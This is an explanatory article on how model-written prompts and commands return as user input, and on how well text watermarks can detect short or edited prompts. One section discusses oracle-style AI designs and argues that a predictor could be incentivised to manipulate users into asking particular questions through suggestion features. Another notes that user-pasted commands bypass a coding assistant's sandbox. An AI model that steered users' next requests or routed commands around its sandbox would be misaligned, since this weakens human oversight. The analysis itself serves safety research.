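# Tracing model-written text when it returns as a prompt or command

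## How text written by a model returns as input

Language models write a good deal of text that people and software then feed to another model, or to the same model in a later conversation. This text includes prompts, plans and instructions for other programs, as well as shell commands, the typed lines that make an operating system run something. When the text returns, it looks much like anything else a user might type.

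In August 2026, the European Union began requiring model providers to mark generated text so that a machine can recognise it. In response, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would carry a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see but the holder of a secret key can test for. To comply with the same rule, OpenAI followed in October for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Recognising a request that began as a model's own suggestion is a different task, and watermarks are only one tool that might do it.

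Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug in a billing program. The assistant fixes it and ends its reply with a prompt for a new chat ("Review the billing module for rounding errors and rewrite any function that handles currency") and a command, `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The programmer pastes the prompt into a new chat and the command into a terminal. The model in the new chat and the operating system both receive the text as the user's input, with nothing visible to show that a model wrote it. The programmer may not have thought about rounding errors before reading the reply.

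### The routes

The simplest route is copying text unchanged, and some products reduce this to a keystroke. *Interactive mode*, a page in the manual for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, describes suggested prompts that appear after a reply. The model running the session writes them, and the user presses Tab to place one in the input box and Enter to send it. In Qwen Code's *Followup Suggestions*, the model predicts what the user "would naturally type next", but if its last reply contained an explicit tip, the software turns that tip into the suggestion. Verdent's manual describes its *Smart Suggestions* as buttons with "no need to craft a prompt". Copied text can also return more than once. When a Claude Code user recalls an old prompt from the history, the software resends the full text of anything pasted into it.

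Pasted text can contain characters that a terminal does not display. Claude Code strips these out when the user presses Enter, to prevent copied text from introducing instructions the user cannot see.

Many people edit a model's text before sending it back. They change a file name, drop a sentence, or join two suggestions. *AI Chains* (2021) tracked such edits in a study of software that links several model calls into one task. The software logged the text before and after every model run and used sequence matching to identify which parts the model had produced. It then separated participants who had only adjusted the formatting from those who had inserted or reworked content.

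A person may also read a model's suggestion, close the window and retype the request in their own words. The request then comes from the model, but the wording is entirely or mostly the person's. Some of the model's phrasing may carry over, as Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, found signs that people's phrasing drifts towards the model's over very long conversations.

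On the remaining routes, nobody need touch the text. A script can pass one model's output to the next call, or a scheduled task can send a stored prompt at a set hour. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work in several steps, also write to each other. When the main model in Claude Code delegates a job to a subagent, it writes the prompt that the subagent starts from. Other routes combine automatic steps with a human choice. In one optional Claude Code feature, a side agent rereads the conversation and writes short notes for the user. The main agent receives a note only if the user chooses to send it, and the software then quotes it in the user's own prompt.

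### Authorship, relaying and independence

"A model wrote this", "the user is only passing on what a model told them to do" and "the user would never have asked" are separate claims. They are easy to confuse, but in ordinary cases one can be true when the next is false.

| What happens | Did a model write the words? | Did someone pass them on? | Would the person have asked anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
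| The programmer pastes the suggested review of rounding errors, which had not occurred to her | Yes | Yes | No |
| She puts that suggestion into her own words and types it | No | Yes, in substance | No |
| She writes a request in Portuguese, has a model translate it, and pastes the English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She types "run the tests" without noticing that the software has suggested the same words | No | No | Yes |

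The translated request shows the difficulty of inferring intentions from a watermark. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, and that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. But the idea is entirely the programmer's, so the request is not a relayed instruction, meaning one whose content came from a model. A test of the wording alone would treat it just like the pasted suggestion.

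A user can relay model-written text and still be making an independent request. Qwen Code's suggestions are meant to predict what the user was about to type, so when one works as designed, the user who accepts it is sending a request they would have made anyway. Whether a request is independent depends on what would have happened if the model had written something else, which the text alone can't show.

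### Why it matters who starts a call

This matters because many safety proposals rely on people to start each exchange. The classic example is the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) lists what earlier work on oracles assumed: the system is confined to one physical place, its operators can reset it, it reads background information through a read-only channel, and it is at least as intelligent as a human. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains that resetting the system after every question is meant to stop it from manipulating its users over many answers. In this design, the oracle may answer badly, but a person always chooses the question.

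A user can carry a model's text past a reset just by copying and pasting it. Suppose that Monday's answer ends by recommending a question for Tuesday, along with some background to include. The operators wipe the system's memory overnight, but the user still has a copy of the answer. On Tuesday the user pastes in the question and the background, and the new session starts from text the old session wrote.

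Armstrong and O'Rorke point out in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfectly boxed system affects the world through its answers, and might talk its controllers into giving it more control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering model as an agent whose actions are text. It argues that even if the model's only goal were to reduce its future prediction error, it would have an implicit incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", acknowledges that some of these concerns could in principle apply to its own design, since a prediction can change the odds of the thing predicted. A feature that suggests the user's next question would give a system with an incentive to manipulate users a very convenient way to do so. These arguments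 are about incentives, and are not evidence that any current suggestion feature steers its users.

Relaying a model's text removes only part of the protection that human initiation provides. When a person initiates a call to a model, somebody decides that the call should happen, and somebody other than the model supplies its content. A person who pastes a model's prompt no longer supplies the content but can still read it first and decide not to send it. Sending the prompt with a one-click button presumably involves less deliberation than writing a paragraph. *From AGI to ASI* names economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomy, and these buttons look like a mild case of it.

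Some designs depend less on who asks. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no", or pick from a short list of approved answers, cannot write anyone's next prompt. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which an outer program may gather information under explicit, audited criteria, while the predictor inside must stay honest and non-agentic. Newly imported documents go through a processing step before they reach the predictor. That step could also cover model-written text that returns, if the outer program treated it as a document. It is less clear that the step would apply if a user typed the text in as a question.

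Everyday software also relies on whether a person initiated an action. Claude Code's `/recap` command, which summarises a session, runs only when the user asks for it. If it arrives in a message relayed from Slack or in a scheduled prompt, the user gets a notice instead. The distinction matters more for shell commands. A line that begins with an exclamation mark goes straight to the shell, without Claude interpreting or approving it, and pasting such a line into an empty prompt has the same effect as typing it. Except in sessions under a strict setting, these commands run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment for commands that Claude runs. With ordinary sandboxing on, a command that Claude wrote can therefore run inside the sandbox if Claude issues it but outside if the user pastes it with a leading exclamation mark.

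### What could recognise returning text

A watermark is embedded in a model's word choices. When several next words would work equally well, a key and the few preceding words determine which one the model picks. A detector with the same key can later check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that the watermark stays with the text when someone copies and pastes it. The software that the text passes through doesn't need to support watermarking.

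An output log is a provider's stored record of what its models have written. When a new prompt comes in, the provider searches the log for the same or similar text. The logging in *AI Chains* was a small version of this, done for research within a single tool. For this to work in a public service, the provider has to keep the outputs, and the text has to come back to someone who can search them.

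Interface provenance is the software's record of whether a person typed a piece of input text, a person pasted it, or a program sent it. The `/recap` rule depends on a simple record of this kind. The record covers only the last step in how the text arrived, so a pasted paragraph may have come from a model, a colleague's email or the user's own notes.

### Terms, with small numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Desmarais equates 200 tokens with about 150 words in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*. "Run the tests" is about three tokens.

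Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, in bits. If the possible tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. If a model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each after "The weather today was cold and", the entropy is 1 bit. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, and a 90/10 split between two words gives 0.47. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the entropy is close to zero and there is no other suitable word for a watermark to favor.

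The key is a secret value that, together with the recent text, determines which of the possible words count as matches. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this matching with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could have been different without changing the meaning. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four that match by chance in an unmarked version.

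A toy detector could report a watermark whenever at least seven of the eight words match. If each word in unmarked text matches half the time, independently of the others, all 256 patterns of match and miss are equally likely, and nine of them contain at least seven matches. The detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly reports as marked, is therefore 9/256, or 3.5%. If each word in marked text matches with probability 7/8, again independently, the detection rate, the share of marked texts it reports, is about 74%. Requiring all eight words to match lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but also lowers the detection rate to 34%.

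Real detectors use longer passages and subtler scores, but they face the same tradeoff between detections and false positives. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. OpenAI's detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Desmarais. A service that tested 10,000 unmarked prompts a day at that rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

### What kinds of evidence exist

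The evidence on watermarks comes from mathematical proofs, controlled tests and attack experiments. The proofs show what a watermark can achieve if the text has enough entropy, but they don't establish how often real prompts do. In controlled tests, researchers generate marked passages, sometimes alter them, and count how many the detector still reports. One OpenAI test used answers to psychology questions from a Reddit forum, which are much wordier than most commands. Attack experiments show how a determined person can remove or imitate a mark, but they don't measure how many people try.

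Much of the information about systems already in use comes from the companies that built them, which is a reason for some caution, although OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Engineering designs and product manuals show what software can record, but seldom how well the record works for tracing text that returns as input.

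Field studies rely largely on public collections of conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat, a million conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024, with location data, request headers and scrambled network addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and covers 25 models, but includes less information about each exchange. Researchers can search these collections for user messages that repeat an earlier reply. The paper's description lists no record of whether users typed or pasted their messages, and a prompt carried over from another company's chatbot would appear without its origin. To learn whether a person would have made the same request without the model's suggestion, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who never saw it, and a conversation log alone does not provide that comparison.

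## What a keyed watermark can prove about a short prompt

A watermark detector calculates how often text written without the key would score as high as the text it is testing. A very low rate is evidence that the key influenced the choice of words. This rate is not the probability that a person wrote the prompt, which also depends on how many marked prompts arrive. Short prompts are hard to test because they have few tokens to score, and each token usually adds very little evidence.

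### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest of the well-known schemes. Before the model picks a token, the software hashes the key and the preceding token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The software uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token before turning the scores into probabilities.

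If δ is 2, a green word's chance of being chosen over an equally likely red word rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word started with a 99% chance, it still has a 93% chance against a green alternative. So the watermark mostly appears where the model gave more than one word a substantial probability.

This scheme changes the model's probabilities, so it isn't distortion-free (the term for a watermark that leaves those probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys). A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but the text less faithful to what the model would otherwise have written. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical deployments have relied on rules of thumb for settings like this, and derives explicit relationships between the settings and the detector's power.

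The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists from the key and the text, counts the green tokens g among the T tokens it can score, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. A z of 4 means the observed count is four standard deviations above γT.

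In a 30-token prompt with γ = 0.25, chance alone gives 7.5 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2.37, so reaching z = 4 takes 17 green tokens, or 57% of the prompt. If the watermark makes only half the tokens green, the average prompt of this length has 15 and falls short. If it makes a share q of the tokens green, the average z reaches 4 at 16γ(1 − γ)/(q − γ)² tokens, which is 48 tokens when half are green and 300 when 35% are. At those lengths the detector still misses nearly half of the marked prompts, because roughly half score below the average. Catching 95% of them would take about 105 tokens in the first case and 630 in the second.

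People often convert z into a false-positive rate using the normal distribution, which gives about 1 in 32,000 at z = 4. But the number of green tokens in a short unmarked prompt follows a binomial distribution, which takes only whole values and, when γ is 0.25, has a longer tail on the high side than the symmetric normal curve. The exact binomial probability of 17 or more green tokens out of 30 is about 1 in 4,600, so the normal distribution understates the false-positive rate by a factor of about seven. To get the rate below 1 in 32,000, the detection threshold would have to be 19 green tokens.

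The bell-curve approximation is less accurate for very short text. If all three tokens of "Run the tests" are green, z is 3, and the bell curve gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 740. The true rate is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, and three tokens can't provide stronger evidence than that under this scheme.

The binomial calculation assumes that unmarked tokens land on the green list independently. Repeated phrases violate this assumption because the same token after the same context always gets the same colour. Well-designed detectors therefore score each pair of context and token only once.

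### The Gumbel-max rule

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a scheme that keeps the model's probabilities unchanged but changes how the software randomly draws each token. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. It then picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate.

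Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.9), or 0.46, and "grey" scores 0.9^10, or 0.35, so "overcast" wins despite its smaller number. To win, "grey" would need a number above about 0.93. Over all possible keys, "grey" wins exactly 10% of the time. Picking the largest R^(1/p) is the same as picking the winner of a race in which each candidate covers a random distance, −ln R, at speed p. Each candidate's chance of winning is then exactly p, so the scheme is distortion-free.

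The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and scores the token as −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text, R is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1. In marked text, the average depends on how much choice the model had. It is 1.5 when the model was choosing between two equally likely words and 2.08 with four, but it stays at 1 when only one word was possible. An improbable word is chosen only if its R is very close to 1, so a word with a 1-in-1,000 chance scores about 7.5 on average.

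For n unmarked tokens, the sum of the scores follows a Gamma distribution with shape n, so the detector can again compute an exact tail probability instead of relying on the bell curve. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a descendant of this scheme, works through a marked sentence about a cat falling asleep in the sun. Its ten scores add up to 23.9, a total that unmarked text would reach about 4.6 times in 10,000.

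That sentence is a very favourable example, with an average score of 2.39. When the same researchers measured marked answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, most tokens averaged 1.42. At an average of 1.4, ten tokens score 14 in total, and ten tokens of unmarked text reach that total 11% of the time. An average marked passage needs about 74 tokens to reach the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

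The detector also can't use the first few tokens of a pasted prompt as evidence. In the TextSeal2 tests, R depended on the three preceding tokens. When a user copies only the suggested prompt from the model's reply, the detector can't recover the words that came before it, so it can't compute R for the opening tokens.

Another drawback of Aaronson's rule is that it always makes the same choice when the key and the preceding tokens are the same, so a user who asks again for a different suggestion may get the same one. In SynthID-Text and textGrain, the key determines only some of the randomness.

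### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scheme, developed at Google DeepMind, that chooses each token through several rounds of selection. The software first draws candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, four for two rounds or eight for three, and the same token can be drawn more than once. In each round, it uses the key and the recent tokens to assign every token a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the 1, choosing at random if they tie. The model outputs the winner of the last round.

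Suppose the four candidates are "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "overcast", paired in that order, and in the first round "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0. "Grey" wins both pairs, so the final round is between two copies of "grey" and can't change the result. If all four candidates had been "overcast", the key would have had no effect.

The detector looks up the 0s and 1s for the words in the text and checks whether their average is above one half. For a single round, the expected average in marked text is 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4, where Σp² is the chance that two draws produce the same word. That comes to 0.625 for two equally likely words and 0.545 for a 90/10 split. Each additional round adds less evidence than the one before, because more of the surviving candidates are copies of the same word.

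### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key may control. Xiang Li, who coauthored its technical report, told Desmarais that entropy is "a resource" and that the method can control precisely how much of it to use. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the mechanism mathematically.

At each step, the software uses the key and the recent tokens to sort the vocabulary into B blocks and to fill a table of B rows and m columns with random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. It rescales this table to get G, then chooses a joint probability π(b, j) for every block b and column j to make Σ π(b, j)G(b, j) as large as possible. This moves probability towards the cells with high numbers.

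Each block must keep the total probability that the model gave it, and each column must receive a total probability of exactly 1/m. The dependence between blocks and columns, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, also may not exceed a budget of βH, where H is the token's entropy and β is a fraction that the developer sets. The key then determines the column. The software draws a block using that column's probabilities, then draws a token from within the block in the model's original proportions. OpenAI's one-sentence description, which appears in iDNES.cz's *ChatGPT bude v EU označovat své výstupy*, lists the same components: optimal transport, Gumbel variables and Kullback–Leibler regularisation.

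When two words are equally likely, H is 1 bit. A β of 0.5 lets the key account for half a bit, which is about enough to raise one word from 50% to 89% and lower the other to 11%. The favored word varies with the key and the context, so neither word becomes more likely on average. The detector finds the table entry for each token's block and column, converts it to a value Y between 0 and 1, and sums −ln(1 − Y) over the tokens, the same score as in Aaronson's scheme.

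### How much evidence a token can carry

Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, describes nearly every model output as a sample from exponentially many possibilities of about equal quality, which leaves plenty of room for a watermark to influence the choice. That seems right for an essay, but a one-line prompt has far fewer good versions. A theorem in *TextSeal2* lets us estimate how much this matters.

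One bit of evidence means that a score is twice as likely in marked text as in unmarked text, and ten bits means about a thousand times as likely. Unmarked text scores ten bits or more at most about once in a thousand tries, so a detector that requires ten bits has a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or less. A detector can keep that rate with less evidence if it is allowed to miss more marked prompts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, catching half of marked prompts takes an average of at least 4 bits per prompt, catching 90% takes at least 8.5, and catching all of them takes about 10.

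Sander and colleagues prove that if a distortion-free watermark removes any entropy, the average evidence it supplies per token is less than the entropy it removes. The entropy removed is the difference between the next token's entropy for someone who doesn't know the key and its entropy for someone who does. At full strength, Aaronson's rule removes all of the token's entropy, while textGrain removes a set fraction. Roughly, a word can't carry more information about the key than the key contributed to choosing the word. The limit applies only to the average, so a lucky passage like the sentence about the cat can exceed it.

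The suggested prompt in the billing example has 14 words, or about 19 tokens. If its tokens averaged 1 bit of entropy and the watermark removed half of it, the prompt would carry less than 9.5 bits of evidence on average. If the tokens averaged 0.2 bits instead, a prompt with the same watermark would need more than 100 tokens to carry ten bits of evidence.

Even these figures are optimistic, because this kind of detector uses only the number belonging to the chosen word, without information about the other candidate words. The table compares the theorem's limit with the average evidence in that number under Aaronson's rule at full strength, calculated from the rule.

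| Choice facing the model at every token | Entropy removed, in bits | Evidence in the chosen word's number, in bits | Tokens for 10 bits, by the theorem's limit | Tokens for 10 bits, from the number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely words | 2 | 0.92 | 5 | 11 |
| Two equally likely words | 1 | 0.28 | 10 | 36 |
| Two words, 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.045 | 21 | about 220 |

A detector that also knew the candidate words and their probabilities could recover the rest. With two equally likely words, it could check whether the model chose the one with the larger number, and each success would provide a full bit of evidence. But those probabilities depended on the conversation in which the model wrote the prompt, and a service that receives only the pasted prompt doesn't have that conversation.

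A partial remedy is to use another language model to estimate how predictable each token was, and give the predictable ones less weight. TextSeal2 includes this as an option. The weights don't depend on the key, so a poor estimate makes the watermark harder to detect but does not create false alarms.

A better distortion-free scheme probably wouldn't shorten the required lengths by much. Sander and colleagues compared their method with the best possible one on 5,169 next-token distributions from a real model. For weak watermarks and one standard kind of score, their method averaged 97% of the best attainable signal-to-noise ratio.

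Finding a marked passage inside a prompt that the user mostly wrote takes even more evidence. TextSeal2's detector searches for one by testing overlapping stretches of several lengths. For a text of n tokens and a shortest stretch of L tokens, it runs about 4n/L tests, so searching a 200-token prompt for stretches as short as 25 tokens takes 32 tests. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, each test has to be 32 times stricter, which requires another 5 bits of evidence.

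A service might also want to know which conversation a prompt came from. Most watermarks are "zero-bit", meaning they show only whether the mark is present. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) studies marks that also carry a message, and gives two constructions that reach the theoretical minimum for errors. Even with these constructions, singling out one conversation among a million takes about 20 bits on top of the ten needed for detection, far more than the billing prompt is likely to hold.

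The EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A provider could therefore follow the code and still leave a short suggested prompt unmarked, such as one shown on a button, if the software generates it separately from the main reply.

### What the limit theorems prove

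He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, look at whole texts instead of single tokens. They require the false-positive rate to stay at or below α for every text a person might write, so at most a fraction α of the possible keys may flag any given text.

A limit on detection follows almost directly. Suppose the model writes a particular wording x with probability Q(x). The chance that the model writes x and the detector flags it can't be more than Q(x), and can't be more than α either. Adding this up over all possible wordings, the detection rate of a distortion-free watermark is at most

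Σ min(Q(x), α)

If the model had 1,000 equally likely ways to word a prompt, the limit at α = 0.1% would be 100%. That many wordings is almost exactly ten bits of entropy, so the two results agree here. With 100 equally likely wordings, the limit would be 10%.

Average entropy can look sufficient even when a detector must miss many of the prompts, though. Suppose the model writes one stock phrasing half the time and otherwise picks among a million rare ones. The entropy is about 11 bits, but no detector can catch more than 50.1% of these prompts at that false-positive rate, because it can hardly ever flag the stock phrasing. Suggested prompts may well follow this pattern, since many are routine requests.

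Letting the watermark distort the model's probabilities raises the limit by no more than the amount of probability moved, so moving 10% raises it by at most 10 percentage points. He and colleagues also prove that some schemes reach the limit, but they describe these results as mainly existential. The schemes treat a text as a whole, while a language model writes one token at a time. The proofs also allow the writer and the detector to share any amount of secret randomness, and they assume the detector sees the text exactly as the model wrote it. A real detector will probably fall some way below the limit.

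Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study which marks remain detectable in edited text as texts grow very long. In their model, a share n^(−a) of the n tokens still carries the mark after editing, and the chance that a token is anything but the most likely one shrinks like n^(−b). Aaronson's scheme is detectable when 2a + b is below 1. textGrain, with a fixed number of columns and a budget that doesn't shrink, has the stricter requirement that 2a + 2b be below 1. For unedited text (a = 0), this chance must therefore fall more slowly than 1/n for Aaronson's scheme and more slowly than 1/√n for textGrain. At 10,000 tokens, these limits are 0.01% and 1%, ignoring constants.

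The cause is textGrain's finite number of columns. Under Aaronson's rule, a very unlikely word needs an extreme number to win, so a single such word can be strong evidence. In textGrain, the unlikely word's number only has to stand out among m columns, which limits how extreme it gets. The paper constructs a toy scheme that uses the same entropy and remains detectable where textGrain doesn't, which shows that budgeting entropy is not the problem in itself.

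These proofs assume that the key's random values are independent at every step, that all tokens are about equally predictable, and that edits hit tokens at random. Under those assumptions, adding up the scores is enough to detect textGrain wherever detection is possible, if the number of columns stays fixed. If that number grows with the length of the text, the sum can miss marks that a more elaborate test would find. The results don't establish whether a 30-token prompt is long enough, because they describe the limit of very long texts and leave out the constants.

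### A million prompts

Out of a million human prompts, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 at 0.1%, and one at 0.0001%. Stricter settings also miss more watermarks, as calculated here with exact binomial probabilities for 30-token prompts and the green list with γ = 0.25.

| Highest allowed false-positive rate | False alarms per million human prompts, at most | Green tokens needed out of 30 | Detection rate if marked tokens are green half the time | Detection rate if they are green 35% of the time |
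|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 14 | 71% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 16 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 21 | 2% | 0.01% |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 marked prompts along with the million human ones, and half the tokens in the marked prompts are green. Requiring 14 green tokens catches about 7,100 marked prompts but also flags about 8,200 human ones, so a flagged prompt is more likely to be human than marked. The count is slightly under the 10,000 false alarms allowed because the threshold has to be a whole number. Requiring 16 catches about 4,300 marked prompts and wrongly flags about 800 human ones. Requiring 21 nearly eliminates false alarms but catches only about 210 marked prompts.

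The strictest false-alarm rates are also hard to check. Sander and colleagues found no formula for unmarked scores that holds exactly in practice, so they set their thresholds by scoring 10,000 unmarked answers under ten keys. Those 100,000 results are enough to estimate a rate of one in a thousand. At a rate of one in a million, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that they would include even one false alarm.

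False alarms also come in clusters. A given text always gets the same score under a given key, so if a popular human-written prompt template happens to score above the threshold, the detector will flag everyone who pastes it. A template that makes up 1% of a million prompts adds either 10,000 false alarms or none, whatever the average false-alarm rate.

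## Measured detection rates on short and edited passages

OpenAI tested its textGrain watermark on English answers to psychology questions from ELI5, a collection taken from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. With a false-positive target of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, Desmarais reports. OpenAI's post gives no results for passages under 200 tokens, according to Southern.

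Meta's tests of TextSeal2 also use ELI5 questions, but they allow only one false positive in a thousand and include answers as short as 100 tokens. OpenAI has not published the code for textGrain, so Sander and colleagues wrote their own version for comparison, and its settings may differ from OpenAI's. Their version detected 65% of 100-token answers and 91% of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 37% and 71% from the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

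The choice of model affected detection more than the choice between the two watermarks. Sander and colleagues, whose company developed TextSeal2, compared it with textGrain at settings that kept repeated answers equally varied. TextSeal2's detection rate on 100-token answers was 11 percentage points higher than textGrain's on Llama-3.1-8B, 1 point higher on Qwen3.5-9B, and 5 points lower on Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI, which developed textGrain, says its watermark matched or beat the other methods it tested.

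Detection also depends on generation settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 on Qwen3.5-9B reduced textGrain's detection rate to 22% for 100-token answers and 55% for 200-token ones. Differences like these may explain why OpenAI's detector missed more 200-token passages than Meta's version did on Qwen3.5-9B, despite allowing ten times as many false positives. OpenAI's model may vary its wording less, or OpenAI may give the key less control over word choice.

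### The cost of speculative decoding

Providers can speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to some point, then adds one of its own. Watermarking that extra token is a problem because reusing the same key values in the obvious way would distort the model's probabilities.

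In Meta's main test, a small Qwen model drafted eight tokens at a time for Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the share of ELI5 answers detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Besides SynthID-Text and textGrain, it includes two earlier schemes. AutoMark mixes a key's values with fresh random noise, and the scheme in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) switches at random between two keys.

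| Scheme | 100 tokens, ordinary decoding | 100 tokens, speculative | 200 tokens, ordinary decoding | 200 tokens, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 54% | 14% | 92% | 41% |
| TextSeal | 42% | 31% | 82% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 64% | 23% | 93% | 55% |
| textGrain, second key for replacement tokens | 65% | 24% | 91% | 59% |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own procedure | 65% | 59% | 91% | 89% |
| TextSeal2 | 63% | 55% | 91% | 87% |

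The answers in these runs were not exactly equal in variety. At equal variety, textGrain's detection rates under speculative decoding were 31% and 67% with a second key, and 52% and 84% with OpenAI's procedure. TextSeal2 reached 59% and 89%.

AutoMark and TextSeal2 choose words the same way under ordinary decoding, so the gap between them shows the effect of the large model's extra tokens. Those tokens made up 37% of the text, and AutoMark had to draw most of them with a second key. Scored with the drafting key, they averaged 0.84, below the 1.0 expected of unmarked text, because the earlier draw with that key had not chosen them.

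TextSeal2 avoids this by continuing the race among the losing words from where it stopped, so the same keys choose the extra token. The extra tokens averaged 1.34, compared with 1.42 for the drafts the model kept. OpenAI's procedure applies the watermark to both models' probabilities before comparing them. This preserves most of the signal but rejects more drafts, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

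A provider that chooses the wrong way to speed up its model could miss more than half of the 100-token passages it would otherwise detect, and users would see no difference in the text.

### Predictable text and the theoretical minimum

Detection is much worse when the model has little choice of wording. OpenAI reported this for mathematics, and Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* gives cooking recipes as another example.

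Detection rates can drop sharply, as they did in Meta's tests on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Sander and colleagues tested 16 answers to each of 100 problems, using speculative decoding and a 0.1% false-positive rate. After 256 tokens, TextSeal2 caught 4% of the answers and textGrain with OpenAI's procedure caught 3%. After 2,048 tokens, they caught only 41% and 38%. The text was also easier for the small model to predict, and each round yielded 5.4 tokens, compared with 2.7 on ELI5.

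These results look very poor compared with the theory. According to *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 16 tokens, about a dozen words, can reach z = 4 if the green list covers half the vocabulary and all 16 tokens are green. If three-quarters of the tokens are green, the average text needs 64 tokens to reach the same score. At 60% green, it needs 400.

Ramchandran, Jordan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for tokens drawn independently from the same distribution, the minimum length needed for detection grows in proportion to (1/h) log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token. More predictable text has lower entropy, so it must be longer to be detected. Ignoring constants, cutting the entropy from 0.2 to 0.02 bits raises the required length more than twentyfold. A dozen words can therefore be enough in some text, while a detector misses most 256-token mathematics answers, because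 the two kinds of text differ greatly in predictability.

Giving predictable tokens less weight recovers some of the loss. On Qwen3.5-27B, it raised textGrain's detection rate from 37% to 44% at 100 tokens and from 71% to 84% at 200.

The prose results above are for English. Sander, Chang and colleagues included five languages in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons, but these measured people's judgments of text quality, not detection. Detection rates in other languages could differ even for the same message. For example, if a tokenizer splits words into many pieces, the later pieces of each word are often almost determined by the earlier ones and add little evidence.

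### Edits

OpenAI also tested how replacing words with synonyms affects detection in 400-token English passages. The detection rate fell from about 92% to 66% with 10% of the words replaced and to 17% with 25% replaced. The starting rate differs from the 95% above because this was a separate test.

Small edits lower detection rates this much because the detector needs the preceding tokens to recompute the key's values. If it uses the three preceding tokens, replacing one token can spoil four scores, its own and those of the next three tokens. When someone replaces a random share e of the tokens, about (1 − e)⁴ of the scores remain intact, which is 66% when e is 10% and 32% when e is 25%.

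The mark raises the total score in proportion to the number of surviving tokens, while random variation grows with the square root of the whole length. If a share s of a text's n tokens still carries the mark, the text is therefore roughly as detectable as an unedited text of s²n tokens.

Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal2 with a three-token context on 200-token answers that contained random replacements. The middle column below gives the s²n estimate for their tests.

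| Tokens replaced | Roughly equivalent unedited length | Measured detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 tokens | 92% |
| 5% | 133 tokens | 83% |
| 12% | 72 tokens | 58% |
| 20% | 34 tokens | 27% |

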